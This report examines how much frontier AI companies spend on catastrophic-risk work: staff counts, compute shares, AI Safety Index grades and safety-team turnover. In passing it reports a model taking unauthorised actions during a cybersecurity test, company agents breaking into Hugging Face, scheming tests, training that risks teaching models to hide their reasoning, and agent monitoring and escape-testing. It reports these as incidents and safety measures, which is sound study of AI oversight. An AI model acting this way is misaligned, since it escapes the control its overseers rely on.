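# How much technology companies and their leaders do to reduce catastrophic AI risk

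## What counts as work on catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether through people's misuse of a system or the system's own behavior. A few "frontier companies", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models, and many of their employees say the risk is real. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of such companies signed a statement warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. A common complaint is that the leading technology companies and their leaders make no dedicated effort to reduce this risk and leave the work to nonprofits and universities.

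The complaint can mean three things. Taken literally, it means that no company sets aside people or computing power for the problem. A weaker version is that companies do something, but very little compared with capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. Olson (2026) took this view in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error". The third version is that outsiders do most of the work, however much the companies do.

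Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a company of 10,000 employs 300 people on catastrophic risk, and all outside groups together employ 200. It would then be true that the company's effort is small compared with everything else it does, but false that it makes no effort or that outsiders do most of the work.

The literal version of the complaint is the easiest to check, since one real team at a company refutes it for that company. Published policies are also some evidence of effort. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies that by August 2025 had set out how they would test their models for severe risks and what protections they would apply. But policies are easy to write. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, found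 that five of them had published fuller policies with "weak teeth", some of which lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Checking the other two versions of the complaint requires numbers, which depend heavily on what is counted.

### Catastrophic and everyday harm

Much of the work called AI safety or "responsible AI" concerns harms smaller than a catastrophe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, lists fairness, privacy and factual accuracy among the qualities a responsible system should have. A bank that audits its credit-scoring model for unequal error rates across demographic groups is doing this kind of work. Such harms are common, and people can at least try to count them. The AI Incident Database, an open record of cases in which AI systems did harm or nearly did, listed 362 for 2025, up from 233 for 2024.

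Estimates of catastrophic AI risk can't be checked against a record of past cases. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety team has prevented either, so arguments about effort rely on inputs, meaning how many people, how many chips and how much money go into the work.

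Work on everyday harm and work on catastrophe are hard to separate because they share staff, tools and often a name. Stanford HAI's definition of "safety" includes emotional well-being, political systems and human rights. Olson's column relies on a count by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai, which found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies. The full text, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, shows that the 373 include people who try to keep chatbots from sending users into psychosis. That work is worthwhile, but it doesn't address catastrophic risk, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 373 do it.

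### The kinds of safety work

Six kinds of work bear most directly on catastrophe. Companies have commercial reasons to do several of them anyway.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that RLHF began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful to users. Other alignment research has not yet brought such a benefit. In "debate", two copies of a model argue and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope this will let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues judged debate too undeveloped to help any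 system already in use.

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. A trained model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, that a person can't understand just by looking at them. Researchers build tools to translate these numbers into concepts, which they could use to check, for example, whether a model that gives a false answer internally represents the true one. The benefit to the product is mostly indirect. Many governments have considered requiring companies to explain their systems' decisions, and these tools might help companies do that.

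Dangerous-capability testing checks, ideally before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, break into computer systems or carry out AI research on its own. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test and reported in August 2026 that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Such a test does not improve the model, though it may help the company avoid a disastrous launch.

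Safeguards stop people from using a model for serious harm. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks those that ask for help with, say, growing a dangerous virus. Another is unlearning, in which developers make a model worse at some dangerous task. Both protect the company's reputation, but ordinary customers gain little from them and are worse off whenever a classifier refuses a harmless request.

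Securing a model's weights keeps thieves from copying the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, so theft could undo much of the other safety work. A company would want this protection even if it weren't concerned about catastrophic risk, because the weights are among its most valuable property. Delaney and colleagues exclude it from their definition of safe AI development and classify it as technical governance.

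Monitoring means watching what AI systems do while they run. It matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Anthropic screens every action by agents on its main internal platform before it takes effect. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the monitors made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. Businesses that buy agents want them to be reliable, so there is also commercial demand for monitoring.

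Much of this work serves two purposes, so the amount counted as safety depends on how it is classified. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers, 31 of them on human feedback. Treating all 31 as product development would cut the total to 49. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They count anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also makes the model safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, have the same aim and also favor classifying work as capabilities when in doubt. They argue that companies under a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel their research, so wrongly calling a project capabilities work does less damage than wrongly calling it safety. They note that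 the simplest rule would be to call everything a company does capabilities work.

That caution makes sense for a legal limit, but it underestimates how much companies do about catastrophic risk, because a technique can make disaster less likely and also help sell subscriptions. The looser rule overestimates it, since it counts safety work that companies would have done purely for profit. There is probably no neutral rule, and a safety share (the part of some stated total that goes to safety work) means little unless the rule used to calculate it is stated.

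### Who does the work

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. It estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other large technology firms mainly fund or supply these developers. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in frontier companies and rent computing power to them, and Nvidia sells the chips. Google and Meta are hard to classify because each has a frontier lab inside a business that mostly does other things. The same safety staff would make up a much larger share of Google DeepMind than of Google as a whole.

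Outside the industry, some nonprofits, such as METR, test models, and others, such as the Future of Life Institute, grade companies. Universities do research that does not require the largest models. Delaney and colleagues give interpretability as an example. A growing number of countries, including Britain, have government institutes that test models.

Private donors pay for part of this work. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, while Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund AI-powered research on disease. It's not obvious whether a gift like Tallinn's should count as a contribution from the industry or from outsiders, because the money came from a technology fortune but the researchers it pays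 may work at a nonprofit. The choice affects how much of the work outsiders seem to do.

### Four yardsticks

The most natural thing to count is people, usually in full-time equivalents (FTE), which add part-time work up into whole jobs. But it is hard to decide whose job qualifies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a count of people in the field, credited one research centre, CFI, with 25 FTE. A reader who worked there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work dealt with the risks of advanced AI, which would make it about six. The same reader asked why the count included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. Counts inside companies are likely to miss some safety work, because an engineer on a product team may spend two days a week on safety without a title that shows it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how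 researchers divide their time, which would help identify this work. Headcounts also become less informative as AI takes over some of the research. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a headcount would leave them out.

Computing power, or compute, does capture the work agents do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety's share depends on whether it is measured against all compute or only R&D compute, which goes to research and training rather than serving customers. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of all compute, other research 4% and safeguard classifiers 4%, with customers and idle machines taking the rest. The 4% for other research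 is about 6% of R&D compute. If the classifiers are included, 8% of all compute might be counted as safety.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed compute allocation as a regular public measure and reported that safety used about 6% of its own R&D compute in a sample week. As Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) notes, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge model. A company could therefore assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still show a much lower share of compute. Compute is also nearly useless for judging security work, which mostly involves people changing how others get access to things.

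Spending is hard to use as a measure, although it could in principle put salaries, chips and grants on one scale. An outsider would need a company's internal accounts to separate safety spending from the rest, and a sum that pays for one researcher at a frontier company might pay for several at a university. It is also easy to count the same money twice, as a donor's gift and as part of a nonprofit's budget. Large AI-related sums may also have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, such as the $200 million that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed to philanthropic programmes that use Anthropic's models to screen vaccine candidates and support health workers and farmers.

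Anyone can check a published paper, but papers leave out the work that companies keep private. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for not publishing: a result may help competitors, it may show attackers how to get around a defence, or the researchers may not want to bother writing it up. Their review found no papers from the three companies on controlling models that might be misaligned, but this is weak evidence about how much of this work they were doing without publishing it. Counting papers also gives a short note the same weight as two years of work by a large team.

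Even with a single yardstick and perfect information, the definition can move the answer a long way. Take an invented company with 1,000 employees, of whom 30 do alignment research, 50 are engineers who build safeguards and 70 are security staff:

| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers only | 30 | 3% |
| Alignment researchers and safeguards engineers | 80 | 8% |
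| All of these and security staff | 150 | 15% |

A critic could honestly publish the 3% figure, and the company's press office could honestly publish the 15% figure. The 3% figure leaves out work on misuse, which is half of what catastrophic risk means. The 15% figure surely includes people who protect payroll and customer records, whom any software firm of that size would employ. For catastrophic risk, 8% looks the most reasonable of the three, though some of the security staff guard the model weights and should be counted too.

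A company's safety share also depends on its total number of staff. Epoch AI's study of job postings found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. But if the invented company did hire 500 salespeople and kept all of the 150, its safety share would still drop to 2%, 5% or 10% of staff.

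## Safety teams inside the companies

Before 2014, almost nobody at a large technology company worked full time on catastrophic AI risk. The few people who studied it were mostly at small outside groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that hoped to build AI with the full range of human abilities. According to press reports at the time, Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Google never announced the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board did anything.

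Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind put AI under dangerous corporate control, according to Mint. The next year, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned a rather philosophical worry into questions that a machine-learning engineer could work on. Its running example was a cleaning robot. One problem was how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase to cross the room faster. Another was how to stop it from switching off its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

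DeepMind and OpenAI each had a few people working on AI safety by the end of 2016, and in 2017 researchers at the two companies together published an early form of RLHF. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused rival.

### The Glass.ai estimate

The teams have grown since then, but the companies don't publish their size. When Olson asked for staff numbers for her March 2026 column, they declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It counted people who align models with human values, keep the models secure or protect users' mental health. It found 373 people, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai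 placed 119 of them at Anthropic, which leaves 254 at the other three companies.

The estimate could be too high or too low. According to Mint, Glass.ai deliberately counted broadly, including "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Many bug hunters are outsiders, so some of the 373 may not belong among the 11,000. But an engineer with a sparse LinkedIn profile and the title "member of technical staff" is easy to miss, even in a deliberate search.

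If 1,000 engineers whom Glass.ai did not count each spent one day a week on safety, they would add 200 full-time equivalents and raise the share from 3.4% to about 5.2%. For the share to reach 10%, the true figure would have to be about 1,100, three times what Glass.ai found. An undercount that large is possible, but the companies would need to give some evidence for it. An overcount, meanwhile, would not make the literal version of the complaint true. If two-thirds of the 373 turned out to work on something else, more than 120 people would remain.

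A safety team can be a small share of a company's staff and still do important work well. Olson notes that roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did the core of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won its chief executive a Nobel Prize, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. She uses both examples to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from small efforts. The examples also suggest that headcount is a poor guide to what a team achieves, at least in research, where one good idea can matter more than a hundred extra people. Headcount is a better guide for work such as monitoring and testing, which grows with the number of models and users.

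### The companies' replies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, and again declined to give a better one. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function". It said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not reply.

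The claim that safety work is spread across teams has some merit. Researchers may invent a way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, and engineers then have to run the detector on millions of conversations without making the model slower or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Those engineers may work on a product team. But the claim is also convenient for companies, because they can justify almost any number of safety staff by saying that safety is everyone's job, and no outsider can then show that too few people do it.

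To make the claim checkable, companies could have staff record their hours for a sample fortnight, much as Chan and colleagues suggest for research time. They could also list the main safety tasks, name a person responsible for each and say who can stop a launch. Cases in which safety work delayed a product would be the most convincing evidence, since a company that treats safety as a side duty will tend to drop it when a deadline is close.

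OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new ones. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A small, separate safety team couldn't do all this work, so a fair number of OpenAI's engineers must be doing safety work under other titles.

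That is weaker support for what OpenAI told Olson in March, because the company rebuilt much of this system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. In the spring, it had told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of a recent model ended only after OpenAI employees were already using the model widely. If safety had been built into every step, one would expect those tests to come first, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company too.

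Like Olson, the Future of Life Institute asked for numbers. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked in each team focused mainly on safety research. It told them to count each person once, under that person's main team. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their size, and Google DeepMind listed none. The lack of an agreed definition is a poor excuse, since the institute supplied one. That definition would have left out the engineers in product teams, but a company could have given the number and added a note about them.

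The companies haven't said why they don't publish these numbers, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The numbers may be embarrassing, and once a company has published one, any later fall becomes news. OpenAI had such coverage in 2024, when *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the safety of highly capable AI had left. Rivals might also use the figures when they recruit. Commercial secrecy probably isn't the full explanation, though, because Anthropic published safety's share of its R&D compute in September 2026, and a competitor would learn at least as much from that.

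### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest outside comparison of the companies, though it does not measure staffing. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, using evidence collected up to June 3 from public documents and survey answers. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies from A to F.

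Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where a B is worth 3.0 and a C is worth 2.0. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. One sentence in the full report gives OpenAI a C+, but the grade table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list a C.

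The table below shows each company's overall grade, its grade for existential safety (the area closest to catastrophic risk), and the number of safety papers relevant to extreme risks it published from 2023 to May 2026. The paper counts come from a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started and the institute extended.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Existential safety | Relevant safety papers | Answered the survey |
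|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 40 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 9 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | 0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | 4 | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0 | No |

The grades for existential safety measure whether a company's effort is enough for the problem, so a low grade doesn't prove that the company barely tries. On the panel's scale, a D means a weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans for keeping control of advanced AI. A company could employ hundreds of excellent safety researchers and still get a D if nobody there had a convincing plan for controlling a system more capable than people. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored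 higher than the rest because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

The overall grade is an even less direct measure of dedicated effort, because existential safety makes up only a sixth of it. The other areas include user privacy, military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company might reasonably refuse to endorse the call and still spend heavily on safety.

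The grades also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims, assess their investment in protecting model weights, or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. Z.ai finished a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, even though Alibaba had published four relevant papers and Z.ai none. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to talk about it. But the panel could only give credit for what it saw, so the lowest grades are less certain than they look.

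### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic told the institute that it had several safety research teams, including ones for alignment, interpretability, safeguards and "frontier red teaming" (testing its models for dangerous abilities). It has published more relevant papers than any other company in the index. One reviewer praised its tests of whether a model could do AI research by itself or would "scheme", meaning hide its real aims from its developers. Another thought the company relied too heavily on interpretability, because detecting a model's bad intentions doesn't remove them.

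Anthropic's survey answer named no team leaders. One leader, Mrinank Sharma, who ran the safeguards research team, had quit in February 2026. His farewell note said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The note is a reason to doubt how much influence Anthropic's safety staff have, but the company does have such staff, so the complaint, taken literally, is false for Anthropic.

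OpenAI gave the institute the most detailed list. Johannes Heidecke led Safety Systems and Mia Glaese led Alignment. They oversaw teams for interpretability, dangerous-capability testing, anti-scheming and control of AI agents, among others. One of these teams, Preparedness, exists expressly to address catastrophic risk. OpenAI created it in 2023 to assess whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or act too independently, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). The company also started a blog in December 2025 to share alignment research in progress. In May 2026 it reported there that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which risks teaching a model to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear sign that the models had become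 harder to monitor.

OpenAI has struggled to keep safety teams and leaders in place. It dissolved its Superalignment team within a year of announcing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised the company to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The 2026 edition doesn't repeat that advice. OpenAI may have rebuilt the teams by then, or the reviewers may simply have turned to other concerns. The 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews whether safeguards are good enough.

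The survey answer was soon out of date as well. In July 2026, the month the index came out, Heidecke was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would be in charge of both groups. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In October David Robinson, who was in charge of writing the safety reports for major releases, resigned and published an essay calling the company's culture broken. Later that month Aleksander Madry, who had led Preparedness until mid-2024 and left the company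 in May 2026, agreed to come back and work on safety with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The July merger, which put safety and research under one executive, is a sensible step if safety works best as part of ordinary research, and it fits what the companies told Olson. But one person now has to weigh safety against the speed of research, and the chief executive may never hear about disagreements that two executives would once have raised. To tell whether the merger has strengthened or weakened safety work, it would help to know how often the new vice-president has delayed research for safety reasons, and whether safety staff can still take an objection to someone else.

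Google DeepMind's publications reveal more about its safety work than its descriptions of itself do. It has published 40 relevant papers, far more than OpenAI and somewhat fewer than Anthropic. In April 2025 its safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long research plan for preventing severe harm from AI that performs as well as the very best human adults. The plan concentrates on misuse by people and on misaligned models. To address misalignment, it proposes that developers first try to train models to have the right aims, then add monitoring and security measures that should limit the damage if the training fails. In December 2025 the company's interpretability researchers gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to more modest methods that could be useful sooner.

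Outsiders can't see how much power these researchers have within Google, and even a team that does first-rate research may have little say over which products a much larger parent company sells. The reviewers could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of the company's top executives. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had urged better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy staff.

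### Meta and xAI

Meta identified a team for "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" within Meta Superintelligence Labs, its main AI division, and a separate AI security team. The first team's remit includes severe risks, so the literal complaint doesn't hold for Meta either, but Meta didn't say how many people are on it. Meta has published nine relevant papers, a thin research record for a company of its size. In April 2026 it added loss of control to the risks covered by its safety framework, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index, although the panel still gave it an F for existential safety.

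xAI comes much closer to fitting the complaint. The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and no relevant papers. The company, which Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired in February 2026, does have a risk management framework from August 2025, with numerical thresholds for a few critical risks. The reviewers dismissed these thresholds as "effectively non-binding", because the framework doesn't establish who decides what to do when a model crosses one. Glass.ai included xAI in its total, but Olson's column doesn't say how many of the 373 work there.

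The lack of evidence doesn't prove that xAI has no safety team, and a few people there presumably run the tests that the company reports. But xAI didn't describe its safety staff when Olson wrote to it in 2026, or when the institute later sent its survey, which xAI had answered for every earlier edition of the index. Describing a sizeable team would have been an easy way to improve its grade, so its silence is some evidence that it doesn't have one.

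### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, and DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese ones, have not published their own safety frameworks or plans for controlling highly capable AI, and neither has any papers on the institute's list. Both have signed general safety commitments, which one reviewer considered too generic to matter much. The panel added that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If they think the danger is exaggerated, Mistral is unlikely to have a large team working on it.

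Both companies do help outside researchers by releasing their models' weights. DeepSeek also releases snapshots taken during training, which let researchers study how a model changes as it learns. These releases are useful for interpretability work, but that benefit is a by-product of a decision to publish models, which also leaves their safeguards exposed. Publishing models can hardly be called a dedicated effort to prevent catastrophe.

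The other two Chinese companies in the index report somewhat more. Z.ai's "10+" technical staff belong to a Safety Center, where they build classifiers and try to prevent "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The only staff number any company gave the institute is therefore for a team that mainly protects current products, though some of its work would also make deliberate misuse harder. Alibaba Cloud divides safety between the team that builds its Qwen models and the wider company's security team. Reviewers gave both companies slightly better marks for having dedicated safety teams, but found little sign that either had a credible strategy for catastrophic risk.

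### Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

Neither Glass.ai nor the institute covered Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, because Olson was interested in four leading AI labs and the institute chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are all on METR's list of companies with policies for severe AI risks. Microsoft has also had an AI red team since 2018, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. But much of the red team's work concerns ordinary security flaws, and having a policy on severe risks doesn't mean that anyone works on them full time.

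Which employees are counted in the total matters even more for companies where most staff don't work on AI. Amazon employs well over a million people, most of them in warehouses and delivery, so even 1,000 people working on catastrophic AI risk would be less than 0.1% of its workforce. It would be more useful to compare that number with the number of people who build its AI models.

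## Computing power and money spent on safety

Safety research depends on computing power as well as staff, so a headcount can miss a shortage of chips that limits the work. Much of the research consists of experiments on large models, such as training one with a new technique and then testing it in thousands of situations, and other teams want the same chips. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to its Superalignment team, but executives turned down requests for compute from the team. One source told Fortune (2024) that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

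### Why compute shows priorities

Frontier companies are short of compute even when they have plenty of money. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, the blogger TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it can't quickly turn that money into working chips. It has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much its customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

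OpenAI has the same problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. He has also predicted that the world won't have enough to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Brockman has an interest in saying so, because OpenAI is raising vast sums to build data centres. But OpenAI had just given up video generation when he spoke to Kantrowitz, which suggests the shortage is real.

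Because computing power is limited, someone has to decide which teams go without it. At OpenAI that is partly the job of Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who has had to rank about 300 projects in a lab of roughly 500 people, according to Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Compute is a better sign of a company's priorities than headcount, because a company can hire twenty more safety researchers without slowing any other team much, but if it gives them a lot of chips, another team has to wait.

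Some research also needs more compute every year. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. Safety research may follow a different trend, since these were advances in capabilities. But safety researchers who want to test their methods on the newest models also have to pay for larger and larger experiments.

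Compute can now replace some staff as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on a safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their goal was to close a performance gap, and they closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

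The agents cost about $22.50 an hour, far less than a researcher at a frontier company. But they had a measurable target, and might do much worse on a problem where nobody can tell whether an answer is right. The demonstration also shows why compute is a flawed measure of safety work. Its $18,000 cost is tiny for a company that spends billions on chips, so a company can do a good deal of cheap, useful work with a low share of its compute.

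### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published the most precise figure so far. In an analysis of 17 September 2026, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July. AI R&D usually includes both safety and capabilities research, and Chan and colleagues define it that way. If Anthropic does too, the rest of its R&D got nearly 16 times as much compute as safety.

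The analysis also gives a figure of about 12%, but press reports disagree about what it measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that 12% of R&D compute went to AI-driven R&D, which AI systems carry out themselves. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* say instead that safety got 12% of the compute within AI-driven R&D, twice its share of R&D as a whole. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

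EconoTimes' reading fits best with the rest of the analysis. Anthropic reportedly discussed two ways to control the pace of development: reserving compute for safety, and limiting the share that AI research agents can use. Applying those rules would require knowing both shares, which would be the 6% for safety and the 12% for the agents. If so, the 12% doesn't measure safety work. All three readings agree on the 6%, except that Bloomberg describes it more narrowly as monitoring.

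The 6% figure also depends on how Anthropic classified its computing jobs. The company called its estimates conservative, according to Business Today, so it may have left out doubtful cases. Neither EconoTimes nor Bloomberg breaks the 6% down by type of work, so it is unclear whether the figure includes monitoring. Besides the monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect, Anthropic has a system that reviews their activity afterwards. That system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes only about 50 of them to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so machines do nearly all of this work. If the 6% includes monitoring, research on alignment and interpretability got less than 6%, and if it doesn't, the company's whole safety effort took more than 6%.

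A single week may also be unrepresentative, because companies train large models in bursts. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units of compute a week. Its share would be 6% in a week when a large training run brings total R&D compute to 100 units, and 10% in a quieter week when the total is 60. A figure for every week of the year would be much more informative. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements.

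Six percent of Anthropic's R&D compute is less than 6% of its total compute, since many of its chips serve customers. If R&D used 60% of the total, a hypothetical figure, safety research would use 3.6%. Counting the classifiers that screen customers' requests would raise that share, as in Dean and Larsen's example.

### OpenAI's shift and overhead

OpenAI has released two figures, but neither is the share of its resources that goes to safety. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Mark Chen said in an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 30 September 2026 that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The summary paraphrases him, so it isn't clear whether he meant all of OpenAI's compute or only what it uses for research.

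A shift is hard to interpret without a starting point. Safety would now have between 7% and 12% of the compute if it had 2% before, but between 15% and 20% if it had 10%. It's also unclear how long the change will last. Days before the interview appeared, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, and a pause frees chips that the company may want back when training resumes.

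Even a temporary shift on this scale would involve a great deal of hardware, so it would count as some effort, whatever one thinks of the events that led to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If Chen was talking about all of OpenAI's compute, and the company's share of the world total has stayed about the same, OpenAI moved between 0.5% and 1.5% of the world's AI compute to safety.

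The other figure is from August, when OpenAI said that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system covered the company's riskiest work, and OpenAI promised not to bill customers for the monitoring. If that work used a quarter of R&D compute, monitoring would add 5% to the R&D total, and if it used all of it, 20%. Chen said in September that OpenAI now monitors every training run, so the system probably covers more than it did in August.

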